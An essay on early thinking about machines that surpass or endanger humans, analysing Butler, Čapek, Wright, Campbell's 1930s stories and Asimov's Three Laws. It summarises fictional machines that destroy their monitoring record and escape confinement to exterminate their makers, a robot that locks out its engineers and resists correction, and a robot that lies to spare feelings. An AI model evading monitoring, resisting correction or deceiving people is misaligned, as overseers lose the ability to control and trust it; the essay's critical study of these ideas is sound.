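# Campbell, Asimov, Good and Vinge: early reasoning about machines that surpass or endanger humans

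## The four men, and the fear of machines before them

The idea that machines might outthink people, and that people might suffer for it, is older than the electronic computer. John W. Campbell, Isaac Asimov, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge did a good deal of the early reasoning about it between 1930 and 1993. Campbell, Asimov and Vinge wrote science fiction. Good was a statistician and wartime codebreaker who took science fiction seriously, and he developed a technical argument from an idea that had until then appeared mostly in stories.

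### The four men

John W. Campbell (1910–1971) studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then Duke University, and was selling stories before he graduated. He wrote about thinking machines mostly between 1930 and 1935. In 1937 he became editor of the American science-fiction magazine *Astounding*, which he renamed *Analog* in 1960 and ran until he died.

Isaac Asimov (about 1920–1992) came to New York from Russia as a small child, trained as a chemist at Columbia University and taught biochemistry at Boston University before he made his living as a writer. His robot stories began to appear in 1940, many of them in Campbell's magazine, and he was still writing them in the 1980s. They made the Three Laws of Robotics famous. These laws require a robot, in order of priority, not to harm humans, to obey them and to preserve itself. Campbell and Asimov both published in the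 American pulps, cheap magazines printed on wood-pulp paper, which spread in the 1920s and gave writers a steady market for stories about robots and evolving machines.

I. J. Good (1916–2009) took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and in 1941 joined the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where he worked with Alan Turing. After the war he became known as a statistician, working in Britain and, from 1967, in Virginia. He wrote about thinking machines from the 1950s to the 1980s, and two of his terms are still used. An *ultraintelligent machine* is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. An *intelligence explosion* is the runaway improvement that follows if machines can design better machines, which then design still better ones. The process in which AI systems improve AI systems is now called *recursive self-improvement*.

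Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He published stories about superhuman intelligence from 1966 on and set out his argument about it in a 1993 essay. He called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence *the Singularity* and held that we could not use our models to predict what came after it. He thought people might reach it through *intelligence amplification*, which means joining people to computers and networks instead of building a separate machine mind. He had no faith in *confinement*, which means limiting a powerful machine's contact with the outside world to keep it safe.

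The four men wrote at very different stages in the development of computers. Campbell wrote his machine stories a decade before ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1945, and Asimov's first robot stories also predate it. Good and Vinge wrote in the age of the *stored-program computer*, which holds its instructions in the same memory as its data and can therefore alter them.

Good belongs with the three fiction writers because he worked on the same question and knew it came from science fiction. In his best-known paper, published in 1965, he found it curious that hardly anyone outside the genre made the point he was making. Vinge later built on that paper.

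Focusing on four men can give a false picture, though. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk up to 1993, opens by warning against supposing that such ideas came fully formed to a few great men. Good and Vinge have their own entries, but Campbell and Asimov appear only in "see also" notes, Campbell under Samuel Butler's letter of 1863 and Asimov under a Jack Williamson novelette of 1947. Asimov's placement is questionable, because he published the Three Laws in 1942, before Williamson's novelette. Campbell's is harder to dispute. If he only repeated Butler, this history should not begin with him, so it matters what Butler and the writers after him had already argued.

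### Depicting a danger, and giving a reason for it

By 1930, many writers had frightened readers with machines. Glenn's *Radium Age AI* (2022) collects more than a dozen examples from before the computer. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), an inventor applies electrical vibrations to a metal brain until it shows signs of consciousness, and the brain then builds a rampaging army of robots 300 feet tall. Hamilton explains how the brain becomes conscious but, by Glenn's account, gives no argument for why a newly conscious brain would want an army.

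Depicting a danger is different from giving a reason for it. A reason must lay out the steps by which machines would come to surpass people or harm them, and each step can be disputed. Surpassing people and harming them need separate reasons, because a machine could be better than people at everything without harming them, and a stupid machine can still kill.

Muehlhauser applied much the same rule to his timeline. When a reader suggested adding the film *The Terminator* (1984), Muehlhauser replied that he could think of no important new idea in it, which the reader had already partly conceded. Even a very good film can fail this test, because a memorable depiction may not change a sceptic's mind.

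### What Butler, Čapek and Wright had already argued

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was a Cambridge graduate who went to New Zealand to farm sheep. He read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed with the pseudonym Cellarius.

Butler began by observing that machines had advanced enormously from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had barely changed. Borrowing from Darwin, he argued that machines develop according to their usefulness to people, much as animals develop through natural selection. The watch descended from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century, and if everyone took to watches, clocks would die out as the extinct reptiles had. People were now breeding into machines a "self-regulating, self-acting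 power", which he thought would be to machines what intellect had been to humans, and over ages would make humans the inferior race.

So Butler does give a reason for thinking that machines will surpass people, but he was oddly cheerful about the harm they might do. He argued that machines need people to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones, so they will keep us much as we keep horses and dogs, and we may be better off for it. That protection lasts only until machines can reproduce without us. Butler thought that day very remote, though he noticed that machinery was already making machinery and that people had every interest in helping it along. He still called for the destruction of every machine, and he argued that anyone who objected that this was impossible proved that our servitude had already begun.

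That last step does not follow, since people could not give up wheat either, and few of them conclude that wheat is their master. Butler pointed to the growing number of men who spent their lives tending machines, but that number measures dependence, not control. The argument has a more serious gap earlier on. If people decide which machines survive, the survivors should suit people, as centuries of breeding produced obedient dogs. Butler needed to explain why machines selected by people would come to rule them.

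In *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has abolished its machines, Butler gave a far better reason than any in the letter for why people who see the danger would carry on anyway. He argued from competition. Machines cannot compete with one another directly, so people compete on their behalf, and anyone who fails to improve his machines falls behind those who do. Fear of losing is enough to keep people improving them, even if nobody wants the machines to win. Butler also explained that people would not rebel because the change is so gradual that their wishes never openly clash with the machines' needs. Turning back also gets steadily harder. The population has grown on steam power, and Butler wrote that suddenly withdrawing it would bring anarchy, as though the number of people had doubled with no more to live on.

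It is unclear how much of this Butler meant. Taylor and Dorin (2020) report in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, that commentators still disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin or criticise him. In 1865 he had sent the same newspaper another letter, which treats machines as extra limbs of the human body rather than as rivals. Whether the argument from competition is sound doesn't depend on what he believed.

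What Butler left out is machine design. In *Erewhon* he made much of the fact that machines already produce other machines, but people still decide what the next one will be like, and so the improvement goes at the pace of human inventors and human trade. He also relied on analogy to get from a self-regulating engine to a mind. George Eliot imagined a similar succession in 1879, with machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. Her addition was that they might do all this with no consciousness whatever. (Butler, according to Taylor and Dorin, thought that she had cribbed it from him.)

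Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Czech in 1920 and first staged in 1921, gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Muehlhauser summarises it as the story of robots that grow in power and intelligence and destroy the human race, except for one man. Besides depicting the revolt, the English version of 1923, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, has the characters argue about what caused it while the robots stand around the house waiting to kill them.

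The robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. The factory mixes the paste for a thousand at a time, and the engineer young Rossum designed them by leaving out whatever does not help with work, such as feeling pleasure or playing the piano. Each costs 150 dollars and replaces two and a half workmen. In the third act Dr. Gall, the head physiologist, confesses that he secretly made some of them more irritable and more like people, and that they now hate their makers. He did it because Helena, the general manager's wife, hoped that more human robots would understand humans better. Busman, who runs the business side, calculates that Gall altered only a few hundred, perhaps one in a million, which he says is "of no consequence whatsoever". He blames the number of robots instead. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and the managers never chose that figure, because "it's the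 demand that controls the output". Gall also blames the governments of Europe for teaching robots to fight.

Busman gives the best reason in the play, and it is close to the one in *Erewhon*. Gall has already explained why nobody stopped. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, the governments want bigger armies and the manufacturers keep ordering robots. This explains how robots became able to beat people, but not why they would want to. Čapek relies on Gall's tampering for the motive, though the play itself gives reason to doubt that explanation. In the first act, at least seven years before Gall started, an occasional robot was already throwing down its work and gnashing its teeth, which the managers blamed on a fault in the mechanism. Radius, the robot who leads the revolt, gives a bleaker explanation in the epilogue. He says that being human requires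 slaughter and domination, as history shows.

The managers have two safeguards of a sort. They hold the only formula for making robots, which they mean to use as a bargaining chip, and Domin, the general manager, plans to build "National Robots" in different colours and languages so that robots from different factories will hate each other. But Helena burns the formula one morning, and the robots take the island the same day, before the managers can try either safeguard. A year later the robots have killed everyone but the builder Alquist, and they cannot make new robots. Eight million robots have died in that year, and within twenty years none will be left. Čapek's robots are superior to people only to the extent that human engineers made them so, and they can only decline once those engineers are dead.

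"Automata", by the British novelist S. Fowler Wright, appeared in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in September 1929. Glenn summarises its three episodes. In the first, a scientist tells the British Association that machines will soon take over the prerogatives of mankind. In the second, set some time after the twentieth century, intelligent machines are everywhere and children are rare. In the third, one of the last humans alive is drawing a picture, a task machines cannot do because it needs imagination. He fails to finish it properly and is to die for this.

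In Wright's account, machines replaced people one occupation at a time. The horse died out after the steam-plough and the motor car arrived. Economic pressure then removed the industrial worker, and fashion removed the domestic servant. Machines replaced ships' crews and pilots, and later chauffeurs. People rebelled, but the machines did not sleep on duty or cry out when hurt, and the men who fought on the machines' side shared the victory. Like Butler, Wright thought that only the destruction of the world's machinery could have prevented this. In his view, that would have taken a terrible enough war.

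The comparison with horses is flawed. Horses dwindled because people stopped breeding them, but people who lose their jobs to machines can still have children. Wright therefore added a collapse in births, which suited his fierce criticism of birth control. Čapek needed one too, and his scientists admit that they cannot explain it. Without such a collapse, economic replacement leaves humanity idle and perhaps destitute, but not extinct.

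Wright did go beyond Butler and Čapek in one respect, since his machines come to design their own offspring, which does not happen in *Erewhon* or *R.U.R.* Taylor and Dorin, in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, suggest that "Automata" was perhaps the first story in the American pulps about self-reproducing, evolving machines. (A British novel, Guy Dent's *Emperor of the If*, had self-reproducing machines in 1926.) Wright's story preceded Campbell's "The Last Evolution" of 1932, so Campbell was not the first to have the bare idea. But Wright seems to have made little use of it. In the passages that Glenn reprints, the machines were already irresistible while their makers still directed and controlled them, and the machines' cheapness and stamina had decided the contest before any machine designed another.

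## Campbell's stories of 1930 to 1935: machines that design better machines

In April 1930, seven months after Wright's "Automata", Campbell published a story in which machines design other machines, and he took care to explain how they came to do so. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who later founded cybernetics, taught Campbell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to a note in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*. MIT also had the calculating machine that Campbell based his first fictional one on.

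### The two stories of 1930

In Campbell's "When the Atoms Failed" (1930), the inventor Stephen Waterson picks up a friend in a spaceship and tells him that a machine invented it. When the friend asks whether a machine can think, Waterson is not sure that it can't. The story names the integraph, an electrical device for solving calculus problems, which the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books (2018) identifies as Vannevar Bush's.

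Waterson's machine does less than that exchange suggests, and it is closer to a very fast calculator than to a thinking machine. Waterson had ideas about the atom but was poor at mathematics, so he improved the integraph until it could work out their consequences. It kept reducing his equations until it reached one for turning matter entirely into energy, which he had not foreseen and was afraid to try. He also credits it with designing part of the ship's drive. But it works on problems that Waterson gives it, and Campbell concedes that a patient man could have done the same work if he had lived long enough. The machine does in an hour what would take a man a lifetime.

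The sequel, Campbell's "The Metal Horde" (1930), certainly has thinking machines. Most of it is a space war, set in 1961, against a fleet from the star Sirius. The invaders land factories on Mars, each of which digs up the soil and turns out a finished warship every eleven seconds. They also have worker machines that build more worker machines, so their numbers grow geometrically. The most interesting part of the story is the history behind the fleet, which Campbell gives only after the war.

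The people of Sirius had calculating machines that often met equations they could not solve. One man used the machines to design a better one. He stated the problem wrongly, and the resulting machine could solve only simple problems, but unlike any earlier machine, it could pick out the relevant facts when he gave it irrelevant data. Machines had been building machines for decades, and now they began to design them as well. Within another decade, a brain-machine could pose its own problems, which Campbell treats as the decisive step. The older machines could have discovered how to release the energy of matter long before, but nobody had given them the problem. The new brain posed the problem itself, solved it, and used the energy to power a second brain that could move.

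The Sirians had two safeguards. They had bolted the first brain to the ground, where it filled a building, and they kept a record of the second brain's every thought. The first safeguard failed when the immobile brain designed a mobile one. The second brain went on to design worker machines that obeyed its thoughts, and then a spaceship, all of which the Sirians could read in the record. One day they found the record destroyed, and the next day the brain was gone. It hid underground on the outermost planet for decades. Then it returned with thousands of ships and in a week killed everyone on the Sirian worlds, except for a group of scientists who had escaped into space after a newer machine picked up the brain's thoughts.

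Campbell also describes a remedy. Before the escape, some Sirians had studied the human brain until they found how to give a machine the emotion "we call devotion, loyalty, or gratitude". They built a brain with this emotion, and it warned them that people had stayed in charge only because they could move and the great brains could not. It advised them to destroy the existing brains and build new ones like itself, but it was too late. Campbell does not explain how the Sirians instilled loyalty, or what a loyal machine would do if its makers disagreed. He assumes that working for people is not enough to make a machine loyal, and that its makers must instill loyalty before it is powerful enough to leave.

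Campbell is vaguer about why the hostile brain was hostile. Its designers wanted something that could state and solve problems, and he says only that it was preparing to rule in man's place. When the surviving scientists destroy it, the other brains it had built fight among themselves because each "wanted supreme power". Any of them could have built a new brain strong enough to conquer the rest, but Campbell's explanation of why none did is garbled. He writes that the new brain would have to bow to its creator, which would be a good reason to build one. He probably meant that the creator would have to bow to the new brain. If so, he had noticed that a machine that builds its own superior runs the same risk as the people who built the machine.

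"The Metal Horde" is therefore Campbell's first story about self-designing machines, earlier than the better-known story of 1932. Its machines exterminate nearly all of their makers. Real machines of 1930 offered little support for the idea. The story's introduction in *Amazing Stories* mentions calculating machines and perhaps mechanical aeroplane pilots, and suggests only that a machine "with almost a working brain" might one day exist.

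### "The Last Evolution"

In Campbell's "The Last Evolution", which *Amazing Stories* published in August 1932, the machines are humanity's allies, and one of them, F-2, narrates. By 2500 machines can think and act independently, and they easily supply everything people need. Most people fill their time with games and mock battles. The human population has fallen from close to ten billion in 2100 to two million, and Campbell doesn't explain why. A few scientists still work alongside the machines, because the two kinds of mind complement each other. Machines reason step by step and always reach the right answer eventually, while people leap to it without knowing how.

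In 2538 a fleet of aliens called the Outsiders attacks with beams that kill every living thing but leave machines unharmed. The machines destroy the first hundred ships, but nearly ten thousand more are a few days away. While the scientist Roal explains that the machines will have to do the fighting, one of them interrupts to show that it has already rebuilt itself with a copy of the enemy's force-screen. Roal, impressed, remarks that man needs thousands of years to change himself.

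The machines then pool all they know in a new brain, F-1, which they finish within a day. F-1 goes to Roal, who is lying on a couch wondering why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls into the proton. He guesses that the two might bend space until they are in a space of their own. F-1 cannot reach this idea by logic, but it works backwards from it to find the energy source that people have sought for centuries. It builds F-2, a smaller machine that runs on the new energy, and wrecks its own generators in doing so. F-2 says that repairing F-1 is possible but not worth the trouble, because "my type is better", and dissolves F-1.

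F-2 and the machines it makes still lose the battle. The Outsiders kill all life on Earth except Roal and his colleague Trest, whom F-2 shelters under a screen it discovers too late to save anyone else. There Roal explains the story's title. He argues that chemical life could begin by accident but a machine complex enough to copy itself could not, so nature needed life to build the machine. Now that the machine exists, it "can evolve, change far more swiftly than life". He expects the next machine to be made of pure force, and thinks man, who has always lived off other things, would only hold it back.

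Roal's claim is about how soon one type of machine gives way to a better one. He does not argue, as Good later did, that each machine will be a better designer than the last and so produce its own successor sooner. The events of the story don't follow that pattern either. The machines need a day to build F-1, and F-1 builds F-2 on the spot, but F-2 then works until long after sunset on the apparatus for making a being of pure force. After that, improvement stops. When F-2 finishes its record 125,000 years later, the solar system holds countless millions of force-beings and nothing has replaced them. The machines also need Roal for the crucial idea both times, since F-2 credits him with the hint for the force-beings too, so they do not surpass people at every kind of thinking.

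Roal's comparison is also flawed. People build better ships without evolving better bodies, and in the story they went from the first primitive machines to thinking ones in six centuries without evolving at all. He should compare machine designers with human designers. Campbell does make that comparison when Roal says that the machines solved overnight a problem that had baffled man for seven centuries, but Campbell simply stipulates this result.

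### The machine that attacks its maker

After humanity is gone, F-2 builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high and uses it to make a white globe of force about a foot across. F-2 tries to probe the globe's mind but cannot. The globe tells F-2 that beings of matter are inefficient and that it can exist alone, then fires at F-2, which has already moved out of the way. A far stronger beam from the power plant hits the globe, which shrinks and vanishes. F-2 repeats the process and gets a golden globe, which tells it that the first attempt nearly destroyed everything. The golden globe shows the Outsiders how helpless they are and sends them home unharmed.

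Summaries of the story tend to leave out the first globe. Taylor and Dorin's *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* omits it and describes machines that get steadily more sophisticated until one of them drives off the invaders. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* (2026) omits it too. Without this scene, the story is one of steady improvement in which nothing goes wrong between one machine and the next.

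The scene anticipates later worries about machines, because F-2 has made something that it cannot inspect and that does not need it. Butler had counted on machines needing people, and a machine that can exist alone removes that protection. F-2 survives because it dodges in time and the power plant is still stronger than the new golden globe. That advantage would not have lasted, since the globe doubles in size almost as soon as it exists. Whether or not Campbell intended it, a maker in this story has very little time to correct a mistake.

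Campbell does not explain why the first globe attacks and the second is kind. As far as he describes it, F-2 uses the same plant and the same process both times, and it tries again without finding out what went wrong. The first globe says it attacks because F-2 is inefficient, but that doesn't explain the attack, since F-2's inefficiency does not harm a being that wants nothing from it. F-2 had itself dissolved F-1 for being an inferior type, and it closes its own record by calling both humans and its own kind "poor and inefficient". F-2 and the globe that tried to kill it seem to agree that the better type should replace the worse, and to disagree only about when that should happen.

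Humans are an exception to this. The Outsiders kill them, and the machines do everything they can to prevent it. F-2 explains that people built the machines for cooperation and that the machines could not exist without it, so the machines found it hard to believe that anyone would kill in order to possess. Roal blames the invasion on "cruel life". Their argument is that aggression comes from life and that dependence keeps machines peaceful. The white globe fits the second part, since it is independent and turns on its maker. But the golden globe is just as independent and turns out to be benevolent, so independence cannot explain the difference between them.

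Nobody in the story mourns humanity for long. Roal tells Trest that man is gone and that it is better so. The story ends with the claim that machines, whether of metal or of force, are better than man. Even the speaker of these last lines is a human being, who has received F-2's record from the future and would rather pass it off as fiction. Boing Boing attributes the lines to F-2, the machine narrator, but F-2's record has ended by then. Campbell presents the outcome that Butler wanted to prevent as a happy ending, but he makes a weak case for it. Roal holds disease, injury and death against human beings, and these are reasons to expect machines to last longer. Whether it is good that they replace us depends on what they do afterwards, and Campbell tells us almost nothing about that beyond the expulsion of the Outsiders.

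### Decline without an enemy

The Outsiders found only two million people to kill, because humanity had already dwindled from ten billion without any enemy. Campbell returned to this second danger under the pen name Don A. Stuart. Black Gate's *The Real "Twilight"* records that the first Stuart story, "Twilight", appeared in *Astounding* in November 1934. The critic Malcolm Edwards, quoted in Dynamic Subspace's *John W. Campbell's "Night"* (2007), says that "Twilight" began a second, moodier phase of Campbell's fiction.

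E. M. Forster had written about this danger a generation earlier. In "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and rely on a single machine for all their bodily needs. They grow feeble, and disaster comes when the machine's repair system fails. In Campbell's "Twilight" (1934), the machines never fail. Ares Sen Kenlin, a scientist from the year 3059, finds himself seven million years in the future, in a city that people left at least 150,000 years before. The taxis still run, and a restaurant serves him a freshly made meal. The machines go on because nobody has ordered them to stop, and Kenlin says the builders had not realised that "things shouldn't go on forever".

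Kenlin eventually finds people, who are small and gentle with very large heads. All they know about the machines is that a certain lever produces a certain result. Their ancestors left recordings, but the language has changed so much that nobody can understand them. There were once machines that could think, until someone switched them off, and no one remembers how to start them again. The people are still very intelligent, but they have lost their curiosity. One of them does quintuple integrals in his head to help Kenlin, but only because Kenlin asks him to.

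They are also dying out. One child is born each month in a city of 100,000. Since nobody lives much beyond three thousand years, twelve births a year could sustain at most about 36,000 people, just over a third of the current population. No other species can take over, because people long ago killed off all the animals. They began with diseases and pests, and each extinction upset the balance of nature and forced the next. Kenlin compares this with the machines, which people had also started and could not stop.

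Campbell plainly wants us to connect the lost curiosity with the perfect machines, but his dates count against a simple connection. On Neptune, Kenlin visits a city that people built about 3.7 million years after his birth, and nobody has touched its machines since. Yet the human race kept advancing until around the five-millionth year, so people went on making progress for more than a million years while they depended on machines that looked after themselves. Kenlin's talk of the race's maturity and old age is a metaphor, because species do not age the way people do. The unreadable records are a better explanation. People who never have to repair anything have little reason to keep the instructions intelligible, and once they lose those, even curious people can learn little about the machines.

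In *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, Taylor and Dorin outline the plot of "The Machine", published in *Astounding* in 1935. A human-like race on the planet Dwranl (nearly an anagram of Darwin) builds a thinking machine and tells it to make better versions of itself. These builders ask for self-improvement directly, whereas machine design grew out of a bungled calculation in "The Metal Horde" and out of a war in "The Last Evolution". The resulting machine provides for all their basic needs. Over time they become less intelligent and less civil, lose the ability to look after themselves, and treat the machine as a god. The machine decides that it is harming them and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently.

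This danger is strange because the machine is benevolent and works perfectly, yet it harms people by giving them what they want. Its departure may well be worse for them. Butler expected anarchy if his contemporaries suddenly lost steam power, and they could still feed themselves. By leaving, the machine also overrules the people it serves, who would surely have asked their god to stay. To do that, it must have some idea of what is good for them apart from what they ask for. Its builders had told it to make better machines, and that task would not give it such an idea.

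Throughout these stories, Campbell thinks hard about how machines might come to design better machines, and much less about why a better machine would want one thing rather than another. His machines want whatever the plot requires. They want to rule in one story and to serve in another, and in "The Last Evolution" two globes from the same apparatus want opposite things. Twice, his characters try to decide what a machine will want. The Sirians build a machine to be loyal, but Campbell, who would later edit Asimov's robot stories, doesn't explain how. At the end of "Twilight", Kenlin restarts five of the thinking machines, connects them and orders them to make "a curious machine", to replace the curiosity people have lost. He allows them a million years to work out how, then goes home without asking how such a machine would treat the people around it.

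## Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and how his stories break them

Campbell never explained how his Sirians built a brain that was loyal to them. Asimov made that problem his subject, and was less interested than Campbell in machines that design better machines. He asked what a manufacturer would have to build into a robot before people would agree to live with it, then looked for ways the answer could fail.

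### The robot as a manufactured product

Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, quotes Asimov's complaint about the robot stories of the 1920s, in which an inventor builds a robot and the robot destroys him. Asimov blamed the fame of Frankenstein and of Čapek's Rossum for this plot, which he called a "dull hundred-times-told tale". He also disliked its moral, because he agreed that knowledge has its dangers but did not think people should respond by retreating from it. His own robots would be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

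Asimov argued that a robot is one more dangerous artefact to which people would add safety features, just as they put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers. In his 1982 collection *The Complete Robot*, he calls his robots "industrial products built by matter-of-fact engineers". His first robot story, "Robbie" (1940), is about a robot who works as a child's nursemaid. The child's father trusts Robbie more than a human nurse because Robbie's makers left him unable to be anything but faithful.

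The comparison with knives explains why manufacturers would want safeguards, but it is less helpful in explaining how they would work. A knife's hilt protects the hand without having to recognise it, and a safety valve opens at a fixed pressure. A robot that must not harm people has to recognise people and foresee harm, so its safeguard is only as good as its understanding. Most of the failures in Asimov's stories come from this dependence on the robot's understanding.

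In a 1976 interview printed in *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), Asimov said he did not expect robots to destroy their creators, because he assumed that people who could build robots would also know enough to build in safeguards. But he thought that machines intelligent enough to replace us should do so, since humans have no divine right to "the top rung". So he doubted that robots would revolt as Čapek's do, but he agreed with the ending of Campbell's "The Last Evolution". His assumption about safeguards is doubtful, because building something and making it safe take different skills. For example, engineers built steam boilers for generations before they learned to stop them exploding.

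### How the laws arose

Asimov dated the laws to 23 December 1940, when he and Campbell were discussing an idea for a story about a mind-reading robot, which became "Liar!". *Robots and Asimov's Three Laws* (2009), a blog post, summarises the account in his memoir *In Memory Yet Green* (1979). Asimov, then 20, remembered Campbell inventing the laws on the spot and counting them off on his fingers. Campbell said he had only summarised principles already present in Asimov's stories. The writer Randall Garrett later suggested that the laws came out of the two men's partnership, and Asimov happily agreed.

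Garrett was probably right. "Robbie" was already in print that December, and its robot, which cannot help being faithful to a child, follows something like the First Law. That supports Campbell's account. But "Robbie" doesn't rank a robot's duties, and the later stories often depend on that ranking. If Campbell added anything, it was probably the ranking. Asimov's memoir appeared almost forty years later, so the details may be unreliable, but each man credited the other, and people seldom invent stories to do that. Asimov dedicated *I, Robot*, his 1950 collection, to Campbell, "who godfathered the robots".

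Another set of three robot laws appeared in print before Asimov's. Black Gate's *The First Three Laws of Robotics* identifies them in William P. McGivern's "Sidney, the Screwloose Robot", published in *Fantastic Adventures* in June 1941. The laws require Sidney to be industrious, efficient and useful. They resemble Asimov's only in number, because none of them concerns harm.

### "Runaround"

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, stated the Three Laws explicitly for the first time. The story appeared in the March issue of *Astounding*. The engineer Gregory Powell recites them to his colleague Mike Donovan, counting on his gloved fingers:

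1. A robot "may not injure a human being" and may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. It "must protect its own existence", provided that this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

Powell and Donovan are on Mercury, where they need selenium to repair the equipment that protects their station from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and his radio signal shows him circling the pool. When the two men approach, he runs off, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

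Powell works out what has happened. Each law sets up an electrical potential in the robot's brain, and when laws conflict, the robot follows the one with the stronger potential. An order pulls the robot towards its task, while danger pushes it back. The order's pull is normally stronger, but Donovan gave this one casually, so its pull is weak. The manufacturer has also strengthened self-preservation in Speedy's model, because each one is "as expensive as a battleship". Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, so the danger increases as Speedy approaches.

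Some numbers, which are illustrative and do not come from the story, show why he runs in a circle. Suppose that the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 4, and that danger pushes him away with a strength of 40 divided by his distance from the pool. At a distance of 20 the push is only 2, so he moves in. At a distance of 5 it is 8, so he backs off. At a distance of 10 both are 4:

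$$\frac{40}{d} = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 10$$

If he moves inwards or outwards from there, the imbalance pushes him back. Nothing pushes him sideways, so he circles the pool at that distance.

Either Donovan or the manufacturer could have prevented this. If Donovan had spoken urgently enough to make the pull 40, Speedy would have reached a distance of 1, which we can call the edge of the pool. If the manufacturer had left self-preservation at a tenth of its strength, the push would have been 4 divided by the distance, and even the casual order would have got him there.

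The men first try to drive Speedy out of his circle by having their other robots throw jars of oxalic acid near him. The acid gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. In the example, this is like raising the 40 to 80, which moves the balance point out to a distance of 20. Speedy retreats, but the gas drifts away, the number falls and he returns to his old circle. Powell realises that changing the obedience or self-preservation potential by any amount will only move the balance point.

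So Powell walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes, and calls for help. The First Law now pulls Speedy towards him instead of the pool. If we give this pull a strength of 1,000, the Second Law's pull of 4 and the Third Law's push of 4 make no difference. Speedy recovers and carries Powell into the shade. Donovan then sends him to a different pool, with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and he returns in 42 minutes.

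Powell recites the laws as a strict ranking, in which a robot may protect itself only when this does not conflict with an order. Under that rule Speedy would have gone straight to the pool, however casually Donovan had spoken. In Speedy's brain, though, the ranking also depends on how strongly each law is activated, so a strengthened lower law can counteract a weakly activated higher one. The manufacturer had a sensible reason for this, because under a strict ranking a careless order could destroy a very expensive machine. But weighing the laws against each other removes the guarantee that a higher law will always prevail. Powell believes that nothing can override the First Law, yet Speedy takes one step towards him, stops and starts reciting again before the law takes effect.

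The station's older robots may not move without a human rider, an extra safeguard their makers added when the public was close to banning robots. When Powell is in danger, his robot apologises and comes to protect him without a rider, ignoring his order to stay away. The restriction therefore holds only until a robot thinks a human needs saving.

The First Law might have prevented the crisis if Speedy had known that both men would die without selenium, but Donovan treated the errand as routine and did not mention this. A robot can apply the law only to dangers it believes exist, so its makers must also worry about what it believes.

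No machine in 1942 could have followed such a law, because none could take a sentence in English and act on it. Powell's balancing potentials resemble the analogue calculators of the time, which worked with continuously varying quantities. Campbell used one of these, the integraph, in his first story.

### "Reason", "Liar!" and "Little Lost Robot"

Asimov published "Reason" in *Astounding* in April 1941 and reprinted it in *I, Robot* (1950). Powell and Donovan assemble a robot called Cutie to run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. Cutie cannot believe that such feeble creatures made him, and he does not believe Earth exists. He concludes that the station's energy converter is the Master, which made people first and then robots to replace them. The engineers build another robot in front of him, but he replies that they only assembled parts the Master created. He converts the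 other robots and bars the humans from the control room, just before a storm that could knock the beam off target and cause it to burn hundreds of square miles of Earth.

Cutie has kept the dials steady because he thinks the Master wishes it, and the beam never wavers. In the book, Powell explains that Cutie was obeying the First Law without knowing it. He could hold the beam better than the engineers could, so he had to disobey them to keep people safe. Asimov must have added this explanation later, because the story came out eleven months before he stated the laws.

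Powell decides that Cutie's beliefs do not matter as long as he does his job. This is reasonable while the instruments work, because keeping the dials steady happens to keep the beam safe for Earth. If an instrument had failed, the engineers would have had to persuade Cutie that it was wrong about a planet he did not believe in, and they had already failed to persuade him that they had built him. The laws protect Earth in this story, but they don't ensure that people can correct the robot.

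Herbie, the robot in "Liar!" (May 1941), can read minds because of an accident in his manufacture. He tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that a colleague she secretly loves also loves her. He tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Both claims are false. Herbie can see that the truth would hurt them, and he counts hurt feelings as harm, so he lies to obey the First Law.

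The law doesn't limit harm to physical injury, though Herbie's builders had thought of it that way. Herbie is also short-sighted, because Calvin's disappointment when she learns the truth is much worse than what he spared her. She takes revenge by pointing out that he can't avoid harming Bogert and the director, who want to know what went wrong in his manufacture. If he tells them, they will be humiliated that a machine solved a problem that defeated them, and if he keeps the answer to himself, they will be frustrated. The strain destroys his mind.

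The ranking of the laws doesn't help Herbie because both options break the same law. He could choose if he could judge one harm smaller than the other, and the balancing potentials of "Runaround" should let him do this, but Asimov seems to have him treat every harm as forbidden outright. A brain that weighs harms can choose in a dilemma, but it will also accept a small harm when the alternative looks worse, and somebody has to decide how it measures harm.

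In "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947), people alter the First Law. Researchers at a space base sometimes have to work briefly in mild radiation. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to rescue them, which interrupts the work, and the radiation destroys the robots' brains. So the company supplies some robots whose First Law forbids injuring people but no longer forbids letting them come to harm. An angry physicist tells one of these robots to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among 62 ordinary robots that look exactly like it.

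Calvin explains why the missing clause matters. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man without breaking its law, because it would know that it was fast enough to catch the weight before it hit him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it and let the man die, because its law no longer forbade harm through inaction.

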